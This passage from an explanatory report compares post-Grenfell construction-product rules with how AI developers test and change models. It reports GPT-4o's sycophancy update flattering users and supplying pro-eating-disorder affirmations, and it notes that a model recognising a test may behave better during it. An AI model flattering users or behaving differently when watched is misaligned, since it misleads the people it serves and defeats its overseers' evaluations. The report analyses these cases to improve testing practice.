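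LABC's own staff misunderstood the rules. One told a colleague that K15 counted as a material of limited combustibility because it was Class 0. When Roper learned of this, he recognised the mistake but kept quiet because it suited Celotex. The building control officer assessing RS5000 drafted LABC's approval before he had seen BRE's classification, and he copied Roper's wording, including a typing error. Two BRE colleagues reviewed Clark's report without asking about the red bands in one photograph or the white boards in another.

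The BBA's handling of Arconic is strong evidence of commercial dependence, though that is harder to prove than a technical mistake. During a review that began in October 2013, the BBA wrote to Arconic at least twelve times asking whether anything had changed, and got no useful answer. It could have suspended the certificate, but did not do that to clients who failed to reply. In January 2015 it decided to complete the review using public information. By then CSTB's website carried summaries showing Classes C and E. Staff thought delay had probably driven the decision, and there was a backlog of reviews, so it may not have been simply a favour to a client. The Inquiry nevertheless thought the BBA's conduct as a whole showed an ingrained willingness to cultivate customers at the expense of standards.

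It made a similar criticism of BRE, which it said had sacrificed independence for financial sustainability. BRE had never trained Clark in how much help he could give a client. AI auditors can face a related pressure when they depend on a developer for access.

UKAS, the accreditation body, had accredited both the BBA and BRE for many years. The Inquiry found that UKAS did not always follow its own policies, did not properly explore the failings it identified, and relied too much on the candour of the bodies it assessed. Its strongest sanction for bad conduct was to suspend or withdraw accreditation. UKAS trusted the BBA to be frank, and the BBA trusted Arconic, so neither UKAS nor the BBA had independent access to the cassette results.

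Even the fire did not lead to a proper check. The certificate the BBA reissued in August 2017 still wrongly gave the polyethylene panel Class B. Wehrle had read the draft without correcting the error. In February 2018, a BBC journalist gave the BBA the reports showing Classes C and E.

### The dispute over state certification

The Inquiry recommended that a state construction regulator assess products and issue the certificates itself. Each certificate would include the test results that supported it, and manufacturers would have to give the regulator the product's full testing history.

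In its February 2025 response, the government agreed to create a single regulator but declined to let it certify products, saying this would create a conflict of interest. The worry is reasonable, since a regulator might hesitate to ban a panel it had certified because that would expose its own mistake. But private certifiers, even licensed ones, would still have the conflict that troubled the Inquiry, since their income comes from the companies they assess.

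The government could require full test histories whichever body issues the certificates. In 2007 a full history would have shown the BBA that Arconic's cassette had failed. A contractual right to that history was not enough, because the BBA had one and did not enforce it. Test reports would not have revealed the boards in the Celotex wall, because the laboratory's own description was incomplete. Somebody would have had to compare the wall with the drawings, as BRE's procedures already required.

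The law professor David Campbell argues in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire* that the Inquiry misunderstood the problem by treating profit-seeking itself as a pathology. Regulation, he says, takes self-interest for granted and tries to direct it towards the public good. He thinks regulators should support the many companies that want to comply cheaply, and should reserve criminal penalties for the worst conduct. He considers most of the failures before the fire routine, and thinks the Inquiry was harsh on companies and lenient towards public bodies. He points out that government had set the energy standards that led to the cladding and had promoted the insulation industry.

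The Inquiry accused LABC, which represents local councils, of "a complete failure" to take basic steps over several years, which weakens the charge of leniency. Campbell's point about profit is stronger. The Inquiry saw an "irreconcilable tension" between regulation and commerce in private building control, which leaves little room for asking how better rules might keep a commercial checker honest. His argument is weaker for the manufacturers, since concealing a failed test is not a routine lapse, and he describes the rigged Celotex test as, on its face, serious corporate criminality.

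### The criminal investigation

On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police sent its final investigation file to the Crown Prosecution Service and asked prosecutors to consider charges against 54 people and 20 companies, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Police submit Grenfell investigation file to Crown Prosecution Service*. The police had said in May that they expected charging decisions in the summer of 2027, as Campbell notes.

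No court has found any company or person guilty of an offence over the cladding, the insulation or their certification. Police submit a file so that prosecutors can decide whether to bring charges, and a public inquiry has no power to determine criminal liability. The Attorney General undertook that prosecutors in this country would not use witnesses' own evidence to the Inquiry against them. If a case reaches trial, the prosecution will have to prove its case, including anything a defendant conceded at the Inquiry, with emails, test records or other evidence.

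## What the Building Safety Act can ban and what proof it can require

Schedule 11 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations on how companies market and supply construction products, and lists what those regulations may contain. The Act does not itself ban any product or require any manufacturer to run a test. Although the power has existed since April 2022, most of manufacturers' current duties come from the Construction Products Regulations 2013. The general safety requirement, which would use the new power, is still a proposal.

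Britain's best-known ban on combustible cladding is part of the Building Regulations and doesn't depend on Schedule 11 either. The government banned combustible materials on high-rise residential buildings in 2018 and extended the ban to high-rise hotels and hostels in 2022, as MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) recounts. The ban restricts where builders may use a material, so a foam board can stay on sale for other buildings. It is based on the material's fire class, so nobody has to show that a particular board would spread a fire, and a manufacturer can't avoid the ban by passing a BS 8414 test.

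### What Schedule 11 allows

Regulations may prohibit the marketing or supply of any construction product that is not a "safe product". A product is safe if it presents no risk to health or safety in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, or if "the risk is as low as it can be compatibly with using the product". Foreseeable use expressly includes a fire. The comparison seems to be with safer ways of using the same product, so a combustible board would not be unsafe merely because mineral wool is a safer alternative.

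Ministers may also draw up a list of "safety-critical" products and set standards for them. A product can go on the list only if the Secretary of State thinks its failure would risk death or serious injury, and only if it has no designated standard, meaning a product standard that the government has made mandatory. The second condition excludes some obvious candidates, such as Kingspan's K15 insulation, which has a designated standard, BS EN 13166.

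Regulations may impose duties on manufacturers of listed products and of products with designated standards. These duties may cover declarations of performance and "other statements or claims" about how a product performs. The regulations may also require manufacturers to test samples, keep documents and samples, and notify authorities of risks. The wording on claims would support a duty to substantiate them, but it does not specify how much evidence a company needs or how recent a test must be. Ministers would have to decide both in the regulations.

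The Act's broadest banning power covers products that comply with every requirement. Regulations may allow an authority to suspend, prohibit or recall such a product if "in the view of the relevant authority" it nevertheless risks causing death or serious injury. The regulations may also give the company an appeal. A similar power over AI would let an authority withdraw a model whose developer had followed all the rules, and any appeal would be about the authority's reasons.

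Regulations may let an authority buy products to test, search premises, seize evidence and stop sales over "suspected non-compliance". Schedule 11 also permits sanctions on suspicion, though the 2026 proposals set a much higher standard for penalties.

Prior approval does not appear in the Schedule. Ministers could perhaps require it anyway, because the opening power covers marketing and supply in general and the later paragraphs do not limit that power. They have not proposed to do so for the general safety requirement.

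### The rules now in force

The 2013 Regulations apply to a product if it has a designated standard, or if its maker has volunteered for a technical assessment. MHCLG's *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement for Construction Products* (2026) puts the regulated share of the market at around 37%, using research by the Adroit Consortium that gave a range of 29% to 61%. The 37% figure is close to Morrell and Day's earlier guess of a third. The wide range suggests that the government still doesn't know precisely how much of the market it regulates.

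For a product in this group, the standard specifies which characteristics matter and how to test them. An initial test establishes how the product type performs. The manufacturer then runs factory production control, a documented system of checks intended to keep each later batch like the one tested. The standard also sets the level of outside checking required, and two levels matter for K15. Under "System 3", a laboratory tests samples the manufacturer has chosen, and the manufacturer oversees its own factory. Under "System 1", an outside body is responsible for sampling and testing, inspects the factory, keeps it under surveillance and issues a certificate.

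The manufacturer then publishes the declaration of performance and applies a UKCA or CE mark, which shows that the product has gone through this procedure. Buyers often take the mark for a safety endorsement, but MHCLG concedes that many designated standards do not address safety.

A manufacturer must make a declaration but need not prove every characteristic on the form. Kingspan's K15 declaration of August 2021 gave Class C for reaction to fire. It gave "NPD" ("no performance determined") for continuous glowing combustion and for the durability of its reaction-to-fire performance against heat, weathering and ageing.

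The law presumes that a declaration is accurate unless there are "objective indications to the contrary". In practice, although the manufacturer has to hold the evidence, somebody else usually has to find the first sign that the declaration is wrong.

Other construction products can go on sale with no testing or compulsory checks. Consumer safety law covers those that consumers are likely to use, but most sales are between businesses. According to MHCLG, authorities cannot act on the remaining products even when they know of a safety problem.

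### The notices against Kingspan

Morrell and Day called past enforcement of the 2013 Regulations "almost totally non-existent". In April 2021 the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) became the national regulator for construction products. That December it stopped Kingspan from supplying K15 made since August under the existing declaration.

The dispute began on 25 October, when Kingspan itself wrote to Birmingham Trading Standards to report that its 100mm board, declared as Class C, had reached only Class D in a test. It said it had quarantined the batch. The regulator tested the same batch and also got Class D. On 8 December it tested a 50mm board from stock that Kingspan had not quarantined, which was also Class D. Five days later Kingspan said that it had in fact quarantined 17 batches, and attributed the problem to two days' production by a supplier.

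On 23 December, OPSS rejected this explanation in its *Prohibition Notice* (2021) on the stock that was not in quarantine. A product standard required the declared class to reflect the worst-performing thickness, and OPSS now had a Class D result from outside the batches Kingspan had blamed. Supplying a product without a properly drawn-up declaration is an offence, and OPSS needed only "reasonable grounds for suspecting" an offence. It did not have to prove that the boards were dangerous, or even that most of them were Class D.

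One failed board therefore shifted much of the burden of proof to Kingspan. Its declaration was legally presumed to be right before the test, but afterwards the regulator could stop sales partly because Kingspan had not provided evidence that the rest of the stock was unaffected. To resume sales, the company had to produce an accurate declaration and obtain consent.

A separate notice, OPSS's *Prohibition Notice* (2021) for Northern Ireland, concerned a change to the product. Since 18 October, Kingspan had been making K15 with a new foil facing, whose adhesive was described in its data sheet as "Flame Retardant", but had kept using the August declaration. The regulator learned of the new foil only when Kingspan answered a formal request for information about the failed boards. It decided that the foil had changed the board's properties so much that the board was a new product, which Kingspan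 should have reassessed and issued with a new declaration.

The regulator used Kingspan's own claims about the foil against it. Kingspan had written that the change brought an "improved reaction to fire" and that every test so far had given Class B or comfortably Class C. Under the standard, a product falls under System 1 if a production step improves its fire class, but Kingspan's declaration had cited System 3. So a manufacturer could need a new assessment, with stricter outside checks, for a change that apparently made the product safer. That is sensible, because a manufacturer should have evidence for a claimed improvement as much as for a claim that nothing has changed.

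Kingspan disputed that there was a safety problem. The trade magazine SpecFinish quoted the company as saying that accredited laboratories had since run single burning item tests on the same batches and found Class C. In the Fire Protection Association's *Kingspan K15 insulation boards suspended from market*, Kingspan also cited Class C results from larger tests and called the issue with its declaration "a technicality". The later tests are evidence in Kingspan's favour, although it commissioned them. The regulator had found no cause for concern about the repeatability of its own 50mm test. A board near the boundary between two classes might be placed in either one when tested.

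The law let the regulator act before anyone settled that disagreement, and the cost of a mistake was fairly small. Kingspan valued the boards it had to take back at £150,000. The regulator issued six notices, three for Great Britain and three for Northern Ireland. It later determined that Kingspan had met the notices' requirements, according to OPSS's *Enforcement Action taken in the period*. On 9 March 2022, Kingspan issued a new declaration for boards made from that date.

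The notices did not apply to boards already installed in buildings. They required a reassessment of the board itself but did not require Kingspan to repeat the wall tests it had used to sell K15 for tall buildings, because a declaration of performance for the board contains no BS 8414 result. After changing the foil, Kingspan used assessments under BS 9414 instead of new tests for some of those walls.

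A private company's response may have mattered as much to sales. LABC Warranty, which provides structural warranties, announced in *Important update regarding Kingspan Kooltherm K15* that from 18 February 2022 it would refuse K15 on new schemes until the product regained its independent certification.

### What has been enough for a ban or a warning

The regulator served two prohibition notices on another insulation company, Unilin Insulation UK, on 19 January 2023, according to OPSS. The white paper includes these and the Kingspan notices among the cases in which the regulator stopped the supply of specific products.

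More recent cases show that the regulator may need little evidence when the paperwork is missing. In October 2025 it banned an ethernet cable after buying and testing a sample. The supplier, Cloudswitched, had declared B2ca, one of the better fire classes for cables, but the sample met only Dca. That December the regulator ordered Metador, which makes doorsets, to warn customers about five of its products. OPSS reports no failed test in that case. Metador had supplied the doorsets without declaring their fire resistance, so nobody could treat them as fire-rated when used externally.

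Sentrin FRI Plywood did not consistently achieve its declared fire performance, and it also had no compliant declaration or evidence of initial testing, according to Inside Housing's *Plywood product that does not meet required fire performance level recalled*. The manufacturers recalled it. For plywood already in a building, OPSS's *Product Recall* advised the owner to consult a fire safety officer or another suitable expert and to consider reviewing the building's fire strategy.

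All these cases depended on an existing duty. The regulator could compare the cable with its declared class, and it could show that the doorsets lacked a required declaration. If a product has no standard and its manufacturer says nothing about fire, the regulator has no declaration to check and no breach of these Regulations to act on, whatever the fire risk.

### The proposed general safety requirement

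The general safety requirement is meant to fill that gap. Mills & Reeve's *Construction products regulatory reforms*, a law firm's summary, describes it and the existing rules as mutually exclusive, so the new requirement would not apply to K15, which has a designated standard. The white paper promises accurate and understandable information for all construction products, but for products like K15 this has to be done through separate legislation.

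Before putting a product on the market, a manufacturer would have to assess its risks. It would need to describe the product's composition, intended use and other foreseeable uses, and explain how it had reduced each risk and what it would warn customers about. It would also have to consider the product's effect on other products likely to be used with it. This matters for cladding, where a panel can change how the insulation behind it burns.

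The assessment must be "evidence-based", but MHCLG does not require a test. A manufacturer could draw on past data, testing or other relevant evidence, in proportion to the risk. It would have to review the assessment if the product or its use changed, if new risks emerged, or after accidents and near misses.

Under a separate rule for marketing, a manufacturer would need evidence for any claim that influences safety or safe use, and could not leave out information that people need to use the product safely. The product information would have to cover the testing done, where relevant to safety. Read strictly, this requirement would prohibit a company from advertising a good result for one form of its product without disclosing a bad result for another. But the proposal doesn't say how strong the evidence must be, and a company hiding a bad result would probably argue that the test was irrelevant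 to safety.

Manufacturers would keep the following for ten years after they last supplied the product:

- the risk assessment and the actions taken to reduce risks, including any tests;
- the original product information and every later version;
- reports of safety incidents and what the company did about them;
- any advice it gave on using the product in a novel or unforeseen way.

The last item would probably include some letters like those in which Kingspan assured builders that K15 suited particular towers.

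Companies would also have to monitor products after sale, investigate complaints and, where the risk justified it, test samples. A company that found a possible breach would have to correct its information, change the product, withdraw it or recall it, depending on the danger.

The regulator could demand documents, enter premises and buy or require samples. The ministry says it wants to prevent "golden samples", meaning specially prepared ones. The regulator could then issue notices to suspend or prohibit sales and to recall products that builders had not yet installed. A company would have seven days to ask a court or tribunal to suspend a notice, which would stay in force in the meantime. For less serious breaches, the regulator could accept an undertaking, a promise to fix the problem by a set date.

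Supplying an unsafe product would be a crime, punishable by an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Failing to assess the risks would be the same offence, so an authority could prosecute a company that hadn't assessed them without waiting for an accident. Failing to keep records would normally lead only to a civil penalty.

The standard of proof would rise with the consequences for the company. The regulator could seize products on reasonable suspicion, but it would have to be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt before imposing a civil penalty instead of prosecuting. A company could defend itself in court by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps, or that circumstances beyond its control had made it impossible to comply.

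A company that carried out the specific obligations effectively would count as having met the overall duty to supply a safe product. This is a potential weakness, because if regulators interpret "effectively" generously, a tidy risk assessment could protect the maker of a dangerous product. Much will depend on whether regulators examine the reasoning and evidence as well as checking that the file exists.

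The ministry planned to introduce the regulations by the end of 2026. Its consultation closed on 20 May. In late November OPSS's *National regulation* page still described the responses as under analysis, and by early December there was no sign that the government had laid the regulations before Parliament.

### Self-declaration, cost and test capacity

Most respondents to the government's earlier green paper supported a general safety requirement. Some worried that it would rely too much on companies declaring their own compliance. They also doubted that importers and distributors had the technical knowledge to check manufacturers' claims.

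The ministry's proposal would add checks along the supply chain. An importer would have to confirm that the manufacturer had completed a risk assessment, and a distributor would also have to check that the documents were suitable. These checks will catch missing paperwork, but probably not a manufacturer that has chosen a favourable test, because a builders' merchant is in no position to challenge a fire laboratory. The proposal relies mainly on the regulator taking its own samples to catch such manufacturers.

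To limit costs, companies asked for requirements in proportion to the risk. The ministry agreed that simple products should need only simple assessments, and it does not intend to prescribe a method or make manufacturers follow a particular quality standard. This will spare makers of low-risk products from commissioning pointless tests, but a company may not know whether its evidence is good enough until the regulator asks for it. Respondents wanted detailed government guidance for this reason, and the ministry expects the regulator to provide some.

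The white paper deals more directly with the certifiers. The national regulator would license every UK conformity assessment body, and the law would require these bodies to act in the public interest. The regulator would also oversee UKAS, which accredits them. A manufacturer in a certification scheme would have to disclose when it had run tests and give the certifier any information that might affect a certificate's validity. Like Arconic's contractual duty to the BBA, this duty would help only if someone enforced it. The regulator could demand relevant test information for any product, certified or not.

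None of this would make every failed test public. The government supports an online "construction library" of product information, but it has not promised that the library will automatically include unfavourable results.

Better testing also needs more laboratories. The government accepts in its white paper that Britain has too few, and it intends to build public testing capacity for enforcement and research. That could make the regulator less dependent on laboratories paid by manufacturers, but it may take some time. According to *Construction products reform white paper published*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, public testing needs a new Act of Parliament, as do the planned rules on offences, liabilities and products critical to safe construction. The government evidently does not think the broad powers in Schedule 11 are enough for the whole programme.

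### How recent a test must be

No power or proposal described here sets a general age limit for tests. Whether a manufacturer needs a new one depends on which rule applies:

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Who must show what | Standard | Is a new test required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of performance | In force | Manufacturer: the declared performance | Methods in the product's standard | When a change makes it a new product, so far as the standard demands |
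| Prohibition notice | In force | Regulator: a suspected offence | Reasonable grounds | No, but a failed test can supply the grounds |
| Ban without a breach | Power to make regulations | Authority: risk of death or serious injury | The authority's view | Not specified |
| Safety-critical standard | Power to make regulations | Manufacturer: whatever the standard requires | Set by the standard | Possibly |
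| General safety requirement | Proposed | Manufacturer: risks assessed and reduced | Evidence in proportion to the risk | Not necessarily; review after changes or incidents |
| Evidence for safety claims | Proposed | Manufacturer: support for the claim | Not specified | Not necessarily; information must stay up to date |

Requiring a new assessment when a product changes is more sensible than requiring one every year. A ten-year-old test of an unchanged board may still be good evidence, but even a recent test stops being good evidence once the factory changes the foam. The manufacturer, however, is the first to decide whether a change matters. In the regulator's view, Kingspan got that decision wrong in 2021, even though anyone would expect a new foil to affect a fire test. An AI developer would likewise be the first to judge whether a change to its model mattered.

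### Voluntary codes and the right to sue

While the government prepares its regulations, industry has its own Code for Construction Product Information, written by the Construction Products Association. Under the Code, product information should be clear, accurate, up to date, accessible and unambiguous. The ministry now proposes similar requirements for marketing. But the Code is voluntary, as OPSS's *National regulation* (2026) notes, so companies that want to keep their product information vague can choose not to sign up.

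A second voluntary code, PAS 2000:2026, covers the safety of a product as well as the information about it. The British Standards Institution published it this year, sponsored by the regulator, after Morrell and Day recommended it. It explains how a manufacturer can show that it took all reasonable steps, including assessing risks before sale and paying attention to feedback afterwards. The proposed defence to prosecution uses nearly the same words, so companies may have a practical reason to follow the code.

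Sections 147 to 151 of the Building Safety Act, which deal with compensation, are already in force. Under section 148, someone with a legal interest in a home can sue a company that broke a construction product requirement, made a misleading statement in marketing a product, or manufactured an inherently defective one. The claimant has to prove, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that the breach, statement or defect helped make the home unfit to live in. A separate section covers cladding products, including conduct before the Act, with a time limit of thirty years, compared with fifteen for new cases.

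The right to sue over a misleading statement helps deter companies from exaggerating, but it leaves the burden of proof on the resident. A resident whose flat has dangerous insulation must find out what is in the wall, who made it and what the company said about it, then link the product to the state of the building. The manufacturer already has most of the test records. The proposed ten-year retention rule would help preserve them, but for a home built with the last boards supplied and finished soon afterwards, it would expire five years before the time limit for a new claim.

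## Test results and released versions of Llama 4 and GPT-4o

AI developers also publish test results that may not describe what customers get. In April 2025 Meta advertised a leaderboard score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not download. Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. It had tested the version it released, but not for the fault that users soon noticed. In two other cases, from 2026, a company changed a product after testers had measured it.

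### How LMArena turns votes into a score

LMArena, since renamed Arena, runs a website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport and online gaming. Each AI model gets a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

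chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. LMArena finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

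A high score means that voters liked the answers, not that the model is safe. But a company could misreport a safety test in the same ways, and enough of the leaderboard's data is public for outsiders to study how such misreporting happens.

### The two versions of Maverick

In its launch announcement, Meta reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, Maverick fell to fifth.

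LMArena also tested the version people could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The fall in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models' scores were very close together, according to The Decoder. But a customer who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different version from the one that had received that ranking.

Meta had disclosed part of this. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name and that no rule specifically prohibited customised models. But Meta had not said that the score did not apply to the free download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also promised to update its policies.

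Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality on services that had not finished setting the models up. That might explain why the same download worked better on one service than on another, but it can't explain a leaderboard score that came from a different model. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

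Meta had published Llama 4's weights, so LMArena was able to settle the matter quickly by testing the version customers received. The British regulator did much the same when it tested K15 boards from stock that Kingspan had not quarantined.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Meta had tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 random comparisons in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta. LMArena privately gave companies the results for their unreleased models and published scores only for models the companies released.

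Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. Their basic statistical argument is still sound. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and which opponents came up. If a company tests several variants and picks the one with the highest score, it tends to pick a lucky one, so that score will on average be too high.

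To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

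The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in.

A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could raise a score meaningfully, though by less than 100 points. The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. With those margins, the top score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average, enough to turn an even contest into a predicted win rate of 53%. Larger gains would need real differences between the variants. LMArena fairly says that helping a company find its best model is good, provided the company then releases that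 model.

Leaving scores unpublished is not always as serious as withholding fire tests, as Arconic did. Arconic hid bad results for a form of panel it was selling, whereas most of Meta's variants never reached customers. Testing the chosen model again and ignoring the votes that led to its selection would correct for luck. Publishing every result would also show how many attempts the company had needed. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing results permanently and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

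LMArena said that any company could test several variants if there was capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also stressed that it published only the released model's score. Willison was disappointed that the reply did not address companies choosing the best of dozens of private scores.

Arena has since improved its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, allows only publicly available models to stay on the leaderboard. A company that previews a model there must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. When a company has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules address the Maverick substitution and much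 of the luck in pre-release scores, but companies may still test several variants and keep the other results private.

### What OpenAI tested before updating GPT-4o

OpenAI's failure with GPT-4o was different, because the company had tested the version it released. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

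During training, GPT-4o wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and the training process made high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

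The updated model endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In one example, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

The update had done well in most of OpenAI's tests:

- Automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, "generally looked good".
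- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- OpenAI normally runs safety checks before an A/B test, so the update had presumably passed those too. They concentrated on malicious users, although they also covered subjects such as suicide and health.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, had researchers working on related problems, and discouraged sycophancy in its published rules for model behaviour. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy and were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and its own favourable measurements, and it released the update because users had liked it.

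The A/B test was a poor reason for confidence because it measured approval, and people often like being flattered. The new reward signal had also trained the model partly to win approval. Testing more users would have made the result more precise, but it would not have shown whether the model's answers were true.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A manufacturer couldn't remove boards from thousands of walls that quickly. But even a few days' exposure mattered, because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement.

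Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence was only an expert's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future, with their known limitations.

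The new sycophancy tests should help catch the same fault. Letting testers stop a release is more useful, because nobody can write a test for every fault in advance, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. But OpenAI still decides whether a tester's concern is serious enough to stop a release.

### Changes after the test in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, a tool that uses its models to write software. It made three changes, dated and described by LeadDev:

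- On 4 March it reduced the default reasoning effort, which affects how much work the model does before answering, from "high" to "medium".
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools, which made its code worse.

The changes affected different users at different times, so complaints varied widely. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems in its own use or tests. It had fixed all three by 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights had not changed. A customer who checked only the model's name and weights would have found nothing wrong.

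Claude Fable 5 is a more encouraging case. Anthropic suspended the model in June because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July under the same name, with a new cybersecurity filter. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the filter would also block harmless coding requests more often.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the effect of the new filter. On its software engineering test, the model solved 54.8% of tasks at the first attempt, about 10 percentage points fewer than in June. Nearly all the loss came from diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a test of professional office work, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%, so repeating only that test would have missed the filter's effect.

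Arena reacted sensibly by discarding Fable 5's votes from before 1 July on four of its leaderboards (*Leaderboard Changelog*).

Even in June, though, Fable 5 had more than one defensible score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI ran it on graduate-level science questions. It got 93.18% when the older Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5's filters had blocked, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. Either figure could be right for some customers, because software companies connecting directly to Fable 5 could choose whether to use Opus 4.8 as a substitute. A published score should state whether the test used a substitute.

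### What should trigger a new test

A manufacturer has to keep testing samples because one batch of boards may differ from the next. A model's weights are easier to check, since every copy should be identical and a company can compute a digital fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. The fingerprint shows whether someone is using the same weights, but it doesn't cover the rest of the product. Kingspan kept the name K15 when it changed the foam, and a model's name can also stay the same when the model changes. In March 2026 Arena gave an older version of xAI's image generator a dated name and reused the plain name for the latest version.

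At least the following can change without a new model name, and each calls for a different retest:

| What changes | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o's five updates | Every safety claim about the model |
| Standing instructions | Claude Code's 25-word limit | The tasks they affect, plus a broad sample of others |
| Default settings | Claude Code's reasoning effort | Abilities and safety at the new setting |
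| Handling of earlier text | Claude Code's discarded reasoning | Long sessions |
| Filters or substitute model | Fable 5 in July 2026 | Harmful and harmless requests, and ability in the filtered subjects |
| Computer service running the model | Arena's change of service for the image model Cosmos3 in August 2026 | A sample of earlier tests, to see whether the results match |

Tools and memory features can change in the same way. A company should also test the live product when users complain, even if it knows of no relevant change, because users noticed the faults in Claude Code before Anthropic could reproduce them. It should test its changes together, since OpenAI's changes looked harmless individually.

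A large AI developer can afford to repeat automated tests. Mercor's office test has 480 tasks, and Fable 5 used about 1.29 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each, or about 620 million for a full run. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, a full run would cost about $3,100, and running the test daily would cost a little over $1.1 million a year.

The cost rises quickly for rare faults. A tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. With tasks as long as Mercor's, that would cost nearly $200,000 at the same price, and it would cover only one fault in one version. A small test can also miss moderate changes. With 480 tasks and a score near 43%, the margin of error is more than four points either way, so Mercor's result doesn't prove that the office work was completely unaffected.

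Tests by human experts are the main obstacle to retesting after every change. SecureBio's biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report, too long for any company to repeat them for every daily change. A practical rule would require full expert testing for new weights and major changes to safeguards, short automated tests for every other change, and a periodic full retest in case many small changes have added up. A company could agree with a regulator in advance when each kind of test is required, as makers of medical software already can in the United States.

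Under a substantiation duty, a company could release a change immediately but would have to stop citing the affected test results until it had repeated the tests. Requiring prior approval would delay the release, even for urgent repairs such as the new instructions OpenAI gave GPT-4o on the Sunday night. An approval system would need an exception that let companies make such repairs first and test them afterwards.

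Whichever duty applies, the company should keep a dated record of each released combination of weights, instructions, settings and filters, and be able to run that combination again. Otherwise, someone investigating a complaint could not test the product the customer used.

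## AI models that recognise a test, and what a pass can show

Suppose a company gives a model 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The model may still have a fault too rare to have come up. If every attempt has the same chance p of failing, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest p they can't rule out satisfies

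(1 − p)^n = 0.05

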